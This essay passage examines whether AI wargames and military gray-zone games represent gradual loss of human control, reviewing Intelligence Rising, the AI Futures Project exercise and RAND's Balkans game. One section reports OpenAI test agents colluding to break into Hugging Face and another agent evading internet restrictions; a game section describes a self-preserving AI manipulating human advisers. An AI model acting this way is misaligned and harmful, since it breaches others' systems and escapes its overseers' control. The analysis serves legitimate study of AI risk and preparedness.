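Still, the evidence on pace supports crisis games less strongly than it first appears, because diffuse change can be fast too. A late takeoff would also leave more time for slow change beforehand. The AI Futures Project expects many of the dynamics in its scenario of competing AI systems to unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035, because they depend more on the speed of takeoff than on its date. But a government that had relied on AI advice for eight more years would probably handle the same emergency differently.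 Taking Lifland's one-in-five chance literally would mean setting two in every ten exercises over a decade or longer.

### Rehearsing an unlikely emergency

A crisis can be worth rehearsing even if it will probably never happen. *Why Wargaming Works* (Perla and McGrady, 2011) argues that organisations dismiss improbable events too easily because preparing for them costs money now. Playing through such an event makes its consequences vivid and helps people weigh the cost of preparing against the risk of not doing so. Perla and McGrady credit the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s with helping to train the commanders who won the war in the Pacific. They also note that a game in July 2004 did not seem to help the US Federal Emergency Management Agency respond to Hurricane Katrina.

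An exercise can cost very little compared with the expected loss from the emergency it rehearses. Suppose an exercise costs $50,000, and the emergency has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would do $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million, so the exercise pays for itself if it reduces the damage by 0.05 per cent.

The same calculation could justify a game about gradual loss of control, so defenders of crisis games need a further reason to prefer emergencies. A reasonable one is that people can't learn much during an emergency. A regulator who mishandles automated lending in the first year can do better in the second, while an official who spends the first day of a cyberattack finding out whom to call has lost that day. This argument fails if the gradual change becomes irreversible before anyone recognises the mistake.

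An exercise can also do harm by teaching false lessons. Perla and McGrady criticise Dark Winter, a smallpox game played by former governors and other senior officials in June 2001, for assuming that each infected person would infect ten others, a rate they consider far too high. They report that designers carried some of the game's assumptions over into exercises about other diseases. An expert can check a transmission rate, but Perla and McGrady find omissions much harder to detect, especially when the missing element reflects badly on the people who design and play the game. A crisis game in which every ministry works as intended may contain such an omission.

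### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

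Defenders of crisis games have this kind of event in mind. Hugging Face had to contain an intruder it could not identify and decide when to tell the public. OpenAI had to work out whether its systems were responsible, stop them and decide what else to halt. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after an agent in another training run got around restrictions on its internet access, the company announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. Managers made these decisions quickly and with incomplete information, and a tabletop exercise could have given them practice.

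Slower changes in deployment and oversight probably also contributed. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board that the agents used. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take about 580 hours, so OpenAI was running agents at a scale that people couldn't supervise without automated help. A week passed between the end of the attack and the discovery that OpenAI's agents were behind it. The weakness extended beyond OpenAI, as Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April.

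This evidence doesn't establish how oversight at either company had changed over the preceding years, but it does suggest what a longer game might include. In a game that opened on 16 July, the players would run an investigation. If the game opened a year earlier, they could decide how many agents a company should run for each person watching, at a time when adding a few more would have seemed harmless. The September incident also came after the first pause had ended, which fits a lasting weakness in supervision better than a single emergency.

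*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, one reader's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports both sides. The writer had expected AI to cause harm mainly through unemployment, surveillance and economic instability, but after the intrusion came to see serious loss of control as the default outcome unless society responds seriously. The writer also worries that bureaucratic inertia will make the response far too slow, even after a vivid emergency, because coalitions and laws take time to build.

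### Whether people would lose control without noticing

Some critics doubt the gradual disempowerment thesis. If they are right, designers have less reason to include gradual disempowerment in a game. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay its writer describes as very rough, argues against the thesis in detail.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose influence as they lose their wages. The essay replies that people would still own the companies and other capital. If AI systems own nothing, all the income from automated production goes to human owners, and if AI systems earn wages, governments can tax those wages. People with money can still pay for the culture they like. Officials and chief executives keep their formal power, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of trouble. On this account, most people might end up powerless, but power would be concentrated in a small group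 of humans.

The essay argues that AI systems would probably have to be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their owners did not intend, for everyone to lose control. The writer guesses that universal disempowerment with well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Mild misalignment may not last, since companies could put millions of AI researchers to work removing it. If AI systems are well aligned and more competent than people, handing decisions to them could be an improvement.

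The essay also makes a point about timing similar to Lifland's. By the time a coup or an AI takeover becomes apparent, it may be too late to respond. A gradual problem, however, becomes easier to understand as it develops, and people can use better AI to help solve it. The writer concludes that work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

Kulveit, writing only for himself, answers objections of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. He calls it a "shell game" to rely on the state to repair the economy and on culture to keep the state accountable when AI weakens people's control over all three at once. This is a good reply to the proposal to tax AI, and it also weakens the argument from ownership, because courts and police must enforce property rights.

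Kulveit argues against leaving the problem to future AI, because a powerful company or government will probably have built that AI, after years in which weaker systems had already changed how the institution works. "Aligned" may then mean aligned with the changed institution. He grants that gradual disempowerment matters most if a rapid loss of control does not happen first, and he calls the risk of a rapid loss unacceptably high. But he says the gradual process also makes coups more likely. He suspects that people avoid the argument because it is uncomfortable or does not suit their careers, which may be true but does not affect whether the argument is correct.

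Gradual change also doesn't guarantee that people will notice in time, as the uncertainty over when Anthropic crossed its own threshold suggests. When the critical essay tries to argue the other side, it imagines a related scenario with about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their systems. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, people who profit from delegation adopt beliefs that excuse it, and leaders distrust one another too much to agree on limits. The writer found this scenario more convincing than expected, but still much less worrying than a takeover by misaligned AI or a human power grab.

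Even if the essay is right, a game about a coup would miss part of the danger. The essay calls the gradual concentration of power an "importantly different route" from a coup, because competition can strip most people of influence without anyone trying to seize it. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a few dozen powerful people, warned of a slow danger, would manage to stop it together. That question is about decisions, so it fits Perla's definition of a game. A designer could put those people at the table, give each of them a good adviser and a profitable reason to keep delegating, and see whether they reach an agreement.

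## How slow change appears in AI games that have been played

Several organisers have published enough about their AI games to show what happens to slow change during play. The fullest account is of Intelligence Rising, which Avin and colleagues tested in its early forms. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, almost 200 hours in all.

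The teams compete to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. CSER, the Cambridge research centre where the game began, describes the usual format in *Intelligence Rising*. Four to twelve people play for about four hours, and each turn represents two years. A game often covers ten to fourteen years, or five to seven turns, which is enough scenario time for a slow change to become large.

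### The rules of Intelligence Rising

The designers revised the game several times, and some of the rules that matter most for slow change came late.

| Version | Rules that bear on slow change |
|---|---|
| Free-form, 2017 to 2019 | Turns of one or two years. Players take many kinds of role, and the facilitator decides every outcome. |
| Tabletop, from 2019 | Four teams: two governments and two companies. Each team has two policy actions a turn. One number stands for "world chaos". |
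| Online, from 2020 | Predefined "concerns" about AI products. Conditions for winning, and for everyone losing together. |
| Policy tree, from 2023 | A new set of rules for AI policies, drawing on research into AI governance. |

The 43 games, even those played in person, essentially followed the online rules. The study excludes games with the policy tree. The 43 games also included a global stability score and simulated American elections, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say when the designers introduced either feature.

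The limit of two policy actions means that the American government takes only 10 to 14 in a whole game. The designers deliberately made attention scarce. Separately from these actions, each team allocates research effort every turn to a chart of AI technologies, in which earlier advances make later ones possible.

Concerns are harmful consequences of AI applications. The designers wrote them in advance, and players can use actions to reduce them. Unaddressed concerns lower global stability. As an invented example, suppose companies create three new concerns each turn, and the two governments use two of their four combined actions on the race and two on concerns. If each action removes one concern, the backlog grows by one each turn and reaches four after four turns, even though the governments have removed eight.

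Every two turns, a dice roll decides an American presidential election. The facilitator considers factors such as unrest over unemployment, foreign interference and the state of the economy. Slow shifts in public opinion can therefore enter the game if the facilitator thinks of them.

These rules show that turn-based games can represent some slow change, since the running stability score falls while players attend to other things. But the numbers that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe cover only stability, budgets, research capacity, and soft, hard and cyber power. A country could leave its courts and banks to AI systems without changing any of these numbers, unless the facilitator ruled otherwise.

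### What happened in the 43 games

In an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and drops to 2 or 3 by turn four, eight years into the scenario. The main causes are unaddressed concerns and hostile actions between the United States and China. They report that slow policymaking nearly always lowered stability.

The designers wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead and generate concerns unless governments acted early, so the falling score is not evidence that AI will destabilise the real world. It is more informative about the players, who could have acted early but mostly did not. Government teams usually responded to harms that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons while companies pursued large-scale job automation. Sometimes a government took strong action on AI safety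 in the first turns and then moved on to other goals.

AI was an issue in American elections from the first or second turn, but it decided the result in only a few games, and only near the end. Gruetzemacher and colleagues see this as a sign that populations, like governments, adapt slowly. However, nobody played the voters, and the facilitator judged which circumstances affected the dice roll, so the pattern mainly shows how three facilitators expected Americans to vote. Elections also took up the American team's attention, and before a vote the team sometimes used all its actions to try to win.

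In the early free-form games, the designers tried including teams that had neither advanced AI research nor the authority to govern it. Those teams had few actions available and tended to have little effect on the outcome. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that leaving such actors out may therefore make the game only slightly less realistic. That is reasonable if the question is who wins the race. A trade union or a bank regulator has little influence over which laboratory finishes first, but could have a good deal of influence over how much a society comes to depend on AI. A game about the race will make such organisations seem powerless whether or not they are.

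Players often resisted the idea that a single company could slowly accumulate enough wealth to control what happens next. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that players may have judged markets realistically, or may have struggled to imagine an extreme outcome, even though the East India Company offers a precedent. This episode is the closest in the study to gradual disempowerment, since a company can grow rich through ordinary sales until nobody can oppose it. Theft of AI models and research secrets, meanwhile, was among the most common events in the games.

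The players' worries also changed as a game went on. In the first couple of turns they tended to discuss privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, especially in games played before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Later they turned to catastrophe. This shift is partly sensible, because the AI systems in the game become more dangerous. But the early problems don't go away when players stop discussing them, as the stability score shows.

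Most games ended with dice rolls. Often several teams completed radically transformative AI in the final turn, and each then rolled to find out whether its system was safe. One unsafe system was enough for a bad ending. If each of three teams had an 80 per cent chance of building a safe system, all three systems would be safe only 51 per cent of the time. Even after an international agreement to slow development until safety could be verified, a roll typically still affected how the game ended.

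Such a roll determines only whether the AI systems are safe. In the milder form of gradual disempowerment, AI systems do what their owners ask and people lose influence anyway, so a successful roll would not rule it out. Teams could also win by building up soft, hard or cyber power, which a government might do while its citizens lost influence over it.

### A future that stays familiar

The pace of AI progress in a game limits how much else can change. The designers made AI progress faster than their own median estimates, mainly to get participants to consider that it might be faster than they expected. The shorter timeline also kept the geopolitical situation fairly familiar throughout. Avin and colleagues had earlier acknowledged their limited ability to run a realistic role-play set in the politics of 2050 or 2100.

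This is practical, because few people could improvise the foreign policy of a state whose parties, alliances and customs they had never encountered. But it means that AI changes enormously in the game while the institutions around it stay recognisable, and gradual loss of control consists largely of changes in those institutions. The designers later found that actual AI progress had come closer to the game's accelerated timeline than they had expected. That supports their choice of pace for the technology, but it is not evidence that ministries, courts and habits would stay the same.

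Small companies also have a minor part. The facilitator can introduce a start-up as a shock, but start-ups have no continuing role. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list this as a weakness of the game because small firms have produced many of the most innovative AI products. They also expect existing AI capabilities to spread through the wider economy with a delay, as the spreadsheet did over several decades. They recommend more specialised games to complement their own. A game about that delay would have to represent many of the firms that Intelligence Rising leaves out.

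### What facilitators remember

Most of this evidence comes from the recollections of Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who ran the 43 games, helped to design them and co-wrote the study. They completed a report form for only 17 games (40 per cent) and wrote client reports on roughly a quarter.

The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the games, gave each of the three facilitators a summary of that person's own forms. Each facilitator then listed lessons independently, and Saeri led a session in which they grouped the lists. This kept any one facilitator from setting the agenda, but it could not recover details that nobody had written down. The facilitators had also been exchanging experiences for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who had never met.

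Facilitators probably remember sudden events better than gradual change. Three years after a game, a facilitator is likely to remember a blockade of Taiwan, but may not remember that nobody mentioned the labour market in turn three. The rating form may have added to this bias. It asked facilitators to rate eleven themes, and the four that Gruetzemacher and colleagues name are all deliberate acts: agreements, military action, espionage and competition for research staff. Counting the actions players took on each subject, and the minutes they spent on it, would give a much better measure of how much slow change was left out.

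Press coverage can further narrow the account of a game. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) led with the race between companies and the military attacks it provoked, and listed misinformation and bias among the other conclusions.

The players were also unusual. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and many groups were already interested in AI risk. If even they reacted late to problems in front of them, less expert players might do worse. But people who already worry about a race to build advanced AI may be especially likely to play one out.

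### The AI Futures Project exercise

The AI Futures Project's exercise covers a much shorter period. Steven Adler, an AI researcher who took part in a session with about a dozen people, describes half-hour rounds that each represented a few months. The players decide how to respond as AI develops at the pace of the project's scenario *AI 2027*, whether or not they agree with that forecast. The roles included the American president, the president's chief of staff, an AI system, which Adler played, and the entire AI safety community, which one person represented.

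Adler began by rolling dice to determine his character's values. The roll produced an AI system that would put its own preservation ahead of what was right for humanity if the two conflicted. The main danger therefore existed before anyone acted, and the players had to discover and cope with it. Adler describes the session as essentially a crisis simulation, and the rules suit that purpose.

When one player represents the whole safety community, the game leaves out some slow changes that could matter even over a few years. Members of the community might gradually take jobs at AI companies, or come to rely on those companies for money and access to models. Each step could be reasonable while the community as a whole became less willing to criticise. A single player is either independent or not, and has no colleagues who could leave to join the companies.

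The format can still represent delegation when it happens quickly. In another session of the exercise, every important character came to need AI advisers, and the AI systems used disagreements between people to advance their own goals. People lost influence through ordinary consultation, without a battle or a theft. But one participant drew the AI systems' goals at random and then decided how to pursue them, so the loss of influence still resulted from that participant's strategy.

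### Animal advocates in a great-power crisis

Giving players a wider range of roles is an obvious remedy for a game dominated by presidents and chief executives, and a game about animal welfare offers some evidence on whether it works. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, adapted the AI Futures Project's exercise to test whether the animal movement's strategies would still work as AI advanced. Nineteen leaders of the movement played four rounds over three hours in Warsaw in September 2025. They took the roles of meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, advocates, funders and the media, as well as governments and AI companies.

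The scenario opened in January 2029. China was introducing Golden Wing, an AI-run system for raising caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. Advocates ran large campaigns against it in several African regions, but consumers largely ignored them because the chicken was cheap and easy to get. In the first round the United States banned cultivated meat, meat grown from animal cells, and progress on alternative proteins stalled there. Rivalry between the United States and China then escalated towards war. Wherever war, unemployment or price rises threatened, governments put food supplies ahead of animal welfare. One donor tried to assassinate the American president.

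Campaigning depends on many people slowly changing their minds, and one participant felt that the usual strategies "didn't have time to play out". The players had spent their careers trying to bring about this kind of change, so they cannot have overlooked it through lack of interest. Giving them suitable roles was not enough, because the game still included presidents, who could reverse in a single action what a campaign had achieved over several turns.

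Slow change progressed further when it served national security. Alternative proteins spread in most countries outside the United States, partly because governments began to treat them as strategic infrastructure. When China proposed a shift towards chicken, which needs less feed, people's cultural attachment to pork hindered it.

A strike in the game resembled what the gradual disempowerment thesis describes. Vegan employees at a large AI company stopped work over the use of its technology in animal farming, and they briefly succeeded. After the second round, the facilitators announced that American laboratories had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). This made the strikers replaceable, and the government ordered the company to fire them.

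Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have influence partly because institutions need their work, and the workers in this game lost their influence because their work was no longer needed. In the game, this happened in an announcement between rounds. In a real company, AI would probably take over one task after another, and the employees might notice their bargaining position weakening and strike earlier. The game showed the result of a slow change but left out the period when people could have responded.

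Sentient Futures warns that the game is not a prediction and says it would change some things next time, such as requiring more of the actions to concern animals rather than the AI race. It also reports that every run ended with escalation between the United States and China. The rules may have produced this seemingly important pattern, since all the runs used closely related rules and had the same organisers.

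### Exercises that open with an emergency

Other recent exercises are explicitly about crises. Each scenario in Day After AGI, a series run by RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, presents an acute crisis. Players act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of senior officials that recommends an American response. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, players represented foreign states and American agencies such as the CIA, and worked to verify intelligence and contain the danger.

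These exercises leave out most slow change because their designers chose a different subject, so they are poor evidence that the format itself pushes designers towards crises. They could still contribute to a skewed overall picture if officials rarely played anything else, but showing that would require a survey of what they play.

Some slow change appears in the three sessions described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. Players debated when a growing number of AI-enabled cyberattacks stops being a routine problem and becomes a national crisis. In the scenario, the state had already funded and publicly supported the company whose model was causing trouble, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. The players were limited by earlier commitments they had not made themselves.

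### Omission or realistic neglect

These results could mean that the games leave out slow change, or that players neglect slow problems because real decision makers do. In the second case, the games would be accurate in this respect.

The defender can draw on research into creeping crises. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines a creeping crisis as a threat to shared values or essential systems that develops over time and across different places. Smaller events give warning of it, attention to it varies, and the authorities do too little about it. In the United States, for example, politicians avoided discussing AIDS for years. The Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. In the Netherlands, experts had long warned about organised crime before a gunman killed the lawyer Derk Wiersum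 outside his Amsterdam house in September 2019. The next day politicians said they were shocked and called for a comprehensive response.

Boin and colleagues draw several explanations from political science. Voters, journalists and politicians can attend to a limited number of problems at once. Politicians may not want to recognise a threat because doing so would expose their earlier neglect. Treating a symptom can make people lose interest while the cause remains. Societies may also depend on whatever produces the threat, as they do on cheap antibiotics, whose overuse breeds resistant bacteria.

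Parts of Intelligence Rising fit this account well. The limit of two policy actions a turn crudely models limited attention. The governments that acted early on AI safety and then lost interest behaved much as Boin and colleagues would expect. In the Swedish Defence University's *Imagining the consequences of creeping crises* (2021), Magnus Ekengren, a co-author of the creeping-crisis research, describes interviews about Covid-19 with officials who had information and figures from other countries. Many did not act until the disease affected their own daily work. Government players in Intelligence Rising likewise had the rules for concerns available and still tended to respond late.

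A game can reproduce a real pattern for the wrong reason. If a rule allows two actions, players must leave most problems alone, whatever real governments would do. An organiser could test whether players' priorities or the limit on actions caused the neglect by running the same scenario with two actions for some groups and six for others.

The research on creeping crises also gives the defender limited support. Boin and colleagues propose a definition and a set of research questions, and their examples are threats that authorities handled badly. These examples cannot show how often governments deal with a slow problem in time, because a problem that is fixed early never becomes an example. Boin and colleagues also distinguish creeping crises from chronic problems such as poverty and inequality, and people who stay rich while losing influence may never experience an event as galvanising as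 Hudson's death.

A more direct way to choose between the explanations is to check whether a slow problem keeps developing in the game while players ignore it. In Intelligence Rising, stability falls when players ignore Concerns, so late action by governments is at least weak evidence that the neglect is realistic. Reliance on AI in banks, courts and ministries has no comparable score. If players never discuss it and the facilitator forgets it, nothing happens, so the game has left the problem out rather than shown players neglecting it.

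The elections fall in between, because slow changes in opinion affect them only through the facilitator's judgement. The animal-welfare game fits the omission explanation better. Its advocates worked hard for a slow change, but the session covered too little time for their work to take effect. Governments in a real emergency might well put food supplies first, but four rounds that end close to a world war cannot show what the same campaigns would have achieved over ten quieter years.

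On this evidence, the games represent slow regulation reasonably well but leave out most of the economic and cultural changes described in the gradual disempowerment thesis. The contrast suggests that written rules help more than varied roles do, though no organiser has tested this by changing one feature at a time.

Players' neglect of slow problems, however realistic, is useful only if they find out about it. Ekengren argues that officials need ways to imagine a slow threat reaching their own region or hospital, and he sees a great need for mutual learning from international crisis exercises. A facilitator could meet part of this need in the debrief by describing what happened to the problems that nobody spent an action on. If the discussion covers only the final dice roll, players may leave without realising they had ignored anything.

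## Military games about pressure short of war

Military games provide a longer record than AI games of how a game's format handles slow threats. For decades, players in American wargames kept raising a slow threat that the organisers had not planned for, and designers later built games specifically to represent it.

### Hostile acts designed to stay below war

Strategists call pressure short of war the gray zone. Wasser and colleagues define gray zone tactics as ambiguous political, economic, informational or military actions that a state uses to pursue its interests while trying to avoid retaliation, escalation or the involvement of other countries. They say these tactics mainly target public opinion, and their examples include the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia's banks, media and government, and Russian funding of separatist movements. No single action would justify a war, but enough of them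 can change which alliance a country joins.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone* (2016) describes gray zone activity as coercive and aggressive but designed to stay below the threshold of open war, and attributes it mostly to powers that want to change some part of the international order. Strategists disagree about how useful the term is. Milevski (2024), in *When Does Gray Zone Confrontation End?*, notes that critics have questioned its soundness and novelty from the start.

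*Competing in the Gray Zone* (Pettyjohn and Wasser, 2020) sorts Russia's tactics by whether they involve violence and whether they have a specific target. Aggressive, directed tactics use or threaten force for a particular objective. Diffuse violent tactics include building ties with criminal and paramilitary groups. Targeted non-violent tactics pursue a near-term goal and exploit the results of earlier "everyday" tactics. The everyday tactics most resemble gradual loss of control. They are cheap, common and non-violent, and they serve the general goal of weakening the West, though it is "unclear exactly how, when or why they will work".

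Moving slowly helps the attacker. CSIS's *Eyes Everywhere* describes a game, set partly on the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard, in which many players felt that the Russians were already too entrenched to remove without unacceptable consequences. Defenders need to act quickly, but most leaders want reliable intelligence before they order anything decisive. By the time they have it, they may be unable to reverse the situation without serious escalation.

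### Rubel's account of what umpires left out

In *Whispers from Wargames About the Gray Zone*, published by War on the Rocks, Robert Rubel argues that American military games contained warnings of gray zone operations from at least the 1980s, and that almost nobody noticed them. Rubel is a retired US Navy captain who once chaired the Wargaming Department at the Naval War College.

Games after the Cold War usually set a blue team, playing the United States, against a red team playing a much weaker country such as Iran or North Korea. Blue planned its moves with army divisions, aircraft carriers and air force wings. Red could not win a conventional fight, so it turned to political operations and special forces. The games' objectives normally concerned conventional campaigns, and the umpires had to fit red's moves into them. They usually ruled that those moves did not have their intended effects,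 so that play could proceed, and described the results in operational terms that blue could interpret.

Suppose red finances protests in a country that hosts an American airbase, hoping the government will ask the Americans to remove their aircraft. If the umpire lets this work, the officers who came to test an air campaign have nothing to do. The game continues if the umpire rules that the government refuses. That ruling may be reasonable in any one game, but if umpires always make it, nobody finds out what losing the base would mean.

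In Rubel's second case, a series of Naval War College games on deterrence and escalation, the United States (Blue) faced another major power (Red) with weaker conventional forces but substantial nuclear ones. Most of the players were senior people from intelligence and policy who knew each other, at least by reputation, and the organisers had told them that signalling mattered. Red kept trying to show how important the disputed issues were to it, but Blue consistently misread the signals, and the crisis escalated when it might not have. Rubel concludes that Blue saw the dispute through its own military superiority, which distorted its reading of Red and its choice of moves.

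The third case is the Joint Land Aerospace Sea Simulation, an educational game about a war in Korea for students from all the senior American war colleges. Students from the service colleges ran the blue commands, and students from the National War College played the red side, North Korea and China. Over a week of moves, red often manoeuvred blue into a difficult political position while blue believed it was winning one operation after another. The blue players were shocked to learn this in the debrief after the game.

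Players can evidently produce a slow or indirect threat without prompting if they have a reason to. Rubel's red teams were weak, so they chose political moves, although critics of AI games expect players to spend their few actions on dramatic ones. In the first group of games, the objectives and the umpires' rulings then excluded the political moves. In the Korea game, the political result remained until the end, but blue missed it because its players were watching something else.

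These failures need different remedies. A better debrief would have helped in the Korea game, because there was a political outcome to discuss. It would not help if an umpire had already ruled that red's political campaign achieved nothing. To address that problem, organisers could record every action players proposed, the effect each team intended, and the effect the adjudicator allowed. The same record would be useful in an AI game, where a facilitator might dismiss an attempt to make foreign ministries dependent on cheap AI because the next turn is supposed to be about a stolen model.

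Changing the objectives may not be enough, because players also rely on habit. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, even in games about competition short of war, players try to make familiar tactics fit, such as joint exercises and sailing warships through disputed waters.

Rubel's account is one practitioner's judgement in hindsight. He draws on dozens of games over four decades, but he does not count how often red made political moves or how often umpires blocked them. He says he did not grasp the pattern until recently, after Russia had taken Crimea and China had built its artificial islands. Anyone who knows what happened later can look back over that many games and find a strange move that resembles a warning. Rubel accepts that these signals are ambiguous and that the games might not have pointed to either event in particular. A researcher could test his claim by recording red's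 political moves and the rulings on them in old game reports, then checking whether umpires treated military moves more generously.

He also grants that there were good reasons for the narrow objectives besides the services' need to justify spending on conventional forces. Planning for the worst case is prudent, and strong forces may deter an attack. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that the conventional war in those scenarios was a real danger. The games were wrong only if officials assumed they covered every way an opponent might act.

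### Why RAND's designers wrote rules

The US Army sponsored the RAND project that produced the Balkans game, in which Russia competes for influence with an American team and a European team. The designers wanted a structured game from the start but did not yet know enough to write its rules, so they began with matrix games, in which players argued over each action and umpires set the odds.

Those early games covered the whole of Europe. Players had so many possible targets and tactics that they sometimes could not settle on priorities. The designers then tried a semi-structured version with a menu of actions, a board, and rough starting probabilities that players could argue up or down. Outcomes still varied too much, and actions remained hard to track. For the final version, the designers fixed the rules and restricted play to ten Balkan countries.

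Wasser and colleagues argue that rules can capture politics, which some designers doubt, because most gray zone tactics are old, whatever they are called. The American diplomat George Kennan discussed "measures short of war" in 1946, and researchers have since studied many of the individual tactics. The game's designers could therefore take the main causes of success from that research and turn them into probabilities.

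Written rules also let players see the assumptions and dispute them. A player who thought covert assassinations succeeded too often could say so, and the adjudicators changed rules during play if the player convinced them.

### How the Balkans game works

Russia's player first chooses three of the ten countries, and play concentrates on those. Each country has four scores from −2 to +2, which rate it relative to the other countries in the game:

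- Orientation is the degree to which the public and the elites support Russian or Western policies.
- Governance is the ability of public institutions to provide basic services, including law and order.
- Economic dependence measures how far the economy relies on Russia.
- Media freedom measures how freely and safely journalists can report on politics.

The designers based the starting values on their own research and on published indexes, such as those of Freedom House and the World Bank, then asked regional experts to check them. Two other numbers track the unity of NATO and the stability of the Russian government. The designers included the stability number partly for gameplay, because they needed something to put pressure on Russia's player.

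The main board is a timeline with two rows for each of the three countries. Teams use one row for actions that take effect within a three-month turn and the other for actions that last a year, such as a propaganda campaign or a programme to train police. They can change the year-long actions only at set times, which represents bureaucratic inertia and the need to coordinate with partners. Each row holds a limited number of cards, so no team can do everything at once.

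Players act by playing cards. Russia's cards range from paying for friendly media and raising energy prices to assassinating a politician and attempting a coup. The American and European cards include sanctions, economic aid, cultural exchanges and help for local police. Players explain what they intend by each card and can ask for a new one if the deck lacks the action they want. The designers planned to stop the game if a team started a war, but did not tell the players, to avoid influencing them.

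Each card lists the scores that alter its chance of success and the score it affects. When a team plays the card for buying key economic assets, for example, the adjudicator uses a table to find the chance of success for the country's economic score, adjusts it if the team's earlier actions warrant that, and rolls a die. If the purchase succeeds, the economic score changes. Baseline chances range from 5 to 40 per cent.

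Some cards have no visible effect at first. For example, collecting compromising material on a journalist changes no score, but it makes a later attempt to discredit that journalist more likely to succeed. Propaganda can succeed partially, and partial successes add up until they shift the country's orientation. Teams play covert actions face down, so opponents know an action is under way but not what it is. The chance of exposing a covert action depends partly on how well the target country is governed.

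### One country's governance over a year

Wasser and colleagues do not print their probability tables or the starting scores, so this example uses invented numbers within their range. A country's governance score starts at 0. Each quarter, Russia plays the card for encouraging unrest, and each success lowers the score by one. The card works more often in a weakly governed state, so its chance of success is 20 per cent at a score of 0 and 30 per cent at −1.

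The American team enters a programme to train officials and judges on the yearly row. The adjudicator rolls a hundred-sided die for it once, at the end of the fourth quarter. Like any action, it succeeds if the roll is no higher than its percentage chance, and success raises the score by one. The chance is 30 per cent if the score is 0 and 20 per cent if it is −1, because better-run governments absorb such help more easily. This example ignores polarisation and orientation, which would also change the odds.

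| Quarter | Score at start | Action | Chance | Roll | Score at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Unrest | 20% | 64 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | Unrest | 20% | 13 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | Unrest | 30% | 47 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | Unrest | 30% | 22 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | Training | 20% | 26 | −2 |

Both actions in the fourth quarter use the score from the start of the turn, because the adjudicator updates scores only after resolving every card. The unrest succeeds and the training fails, so the country ends the year at −2.

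If the unrest in the second quarter had failed and every later roll had been the same, the score would still have been 0 going into the fourth quarter. The unrest that quarter would have failed, because 22 is above 20, and the training would have succeeded, because 26 is below 30. The country would have finished at +1. The one success in the second quarter therefore changed the final score by three points.

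Ignoring the training, four attempts at unrest push the score down to −2 about 25 per cent of the time under these rules. If the chance stayed at 20 per cent whatever the score, that would happen only 18 per cent of the time. Early damage makes later damage more likely, as it might in a real state with weakened courts and police.

### Limits that the designers concede

The game covers several quarterly turns and rarely more than three years, which Wasser and colleagues admit is short for a competition of this kind. They suggest longer turns as a possible extension but warn that this would change how some tactics work. The rules also represent only a few of the ways actions combine or build on each other, which is a serious limit because gray zone campaigns depend on accumulation. A designer can learn little from studies of individual tactics about what happens when a government uses ten of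 them together for a decade.

Wasser and colleagues claim only that their probabilities agree with the literature and with the experts who played, not that they are correct. Errors can compound because several factors often affect one roll. In the worked example, a designer who set the first chance slightly too high would also make every later fall too likely. The designers worried that players would mistake the results for predictions, so they explained the game's limitations at the start and end.

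In the game, an election is a random draw that leaves the country's orientation unchanged or moves it slightly towards Russia or the West. Teams can influence the draw in the six months beforehand, but only a little, because the designers found no conclusive evidence that Russian interference had ever altered an election result. This choice was defensible, but slow influence is hard to measure, and if designers give small effects to everything that nobody has measured, slow influence will hardly matter in their games.

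A game can represent a slow threat without exaggerating it. Drawing on the project's games and on wider research, Pettyjohn and Wasser judged that Russia's tactics worked best where a state was already fragile or polarised. They thought the tactics had backfired strategically by strengthening European unity, and that the West might be winning without realising it. The games give these judgements limited support, though, because the designers had already capped the baseline chance of any action at 40 per cent.

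### A slow threat with a planner and one without

The Balkans game takes about a day to play, which shows that designers can fit some slow political change into an ordinary session. Its yearly commitments, partial successes and scores that alter later odds would suit a game about a subject such as banks' reliance on AI. RAND's designers could consult published indexes and accounts of past campaigns, but researchers have yet to develop many of the measurements that a game about gradual disempowerment would need, so its numbers would be harder to justify.

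A deeper difference is that someone directs gray zone pressure. Pettyjohn and Wasser call some tactics diffuse because they lack a specific target, but a single government can still order, fund and stop them. In a diffuse loss of control to AI, the decisions are spread among millions of people. Russia's player has a reason to push the scores every turn, while an AI game may have no player whose aim is to make ministries lose the ability to work without AI.

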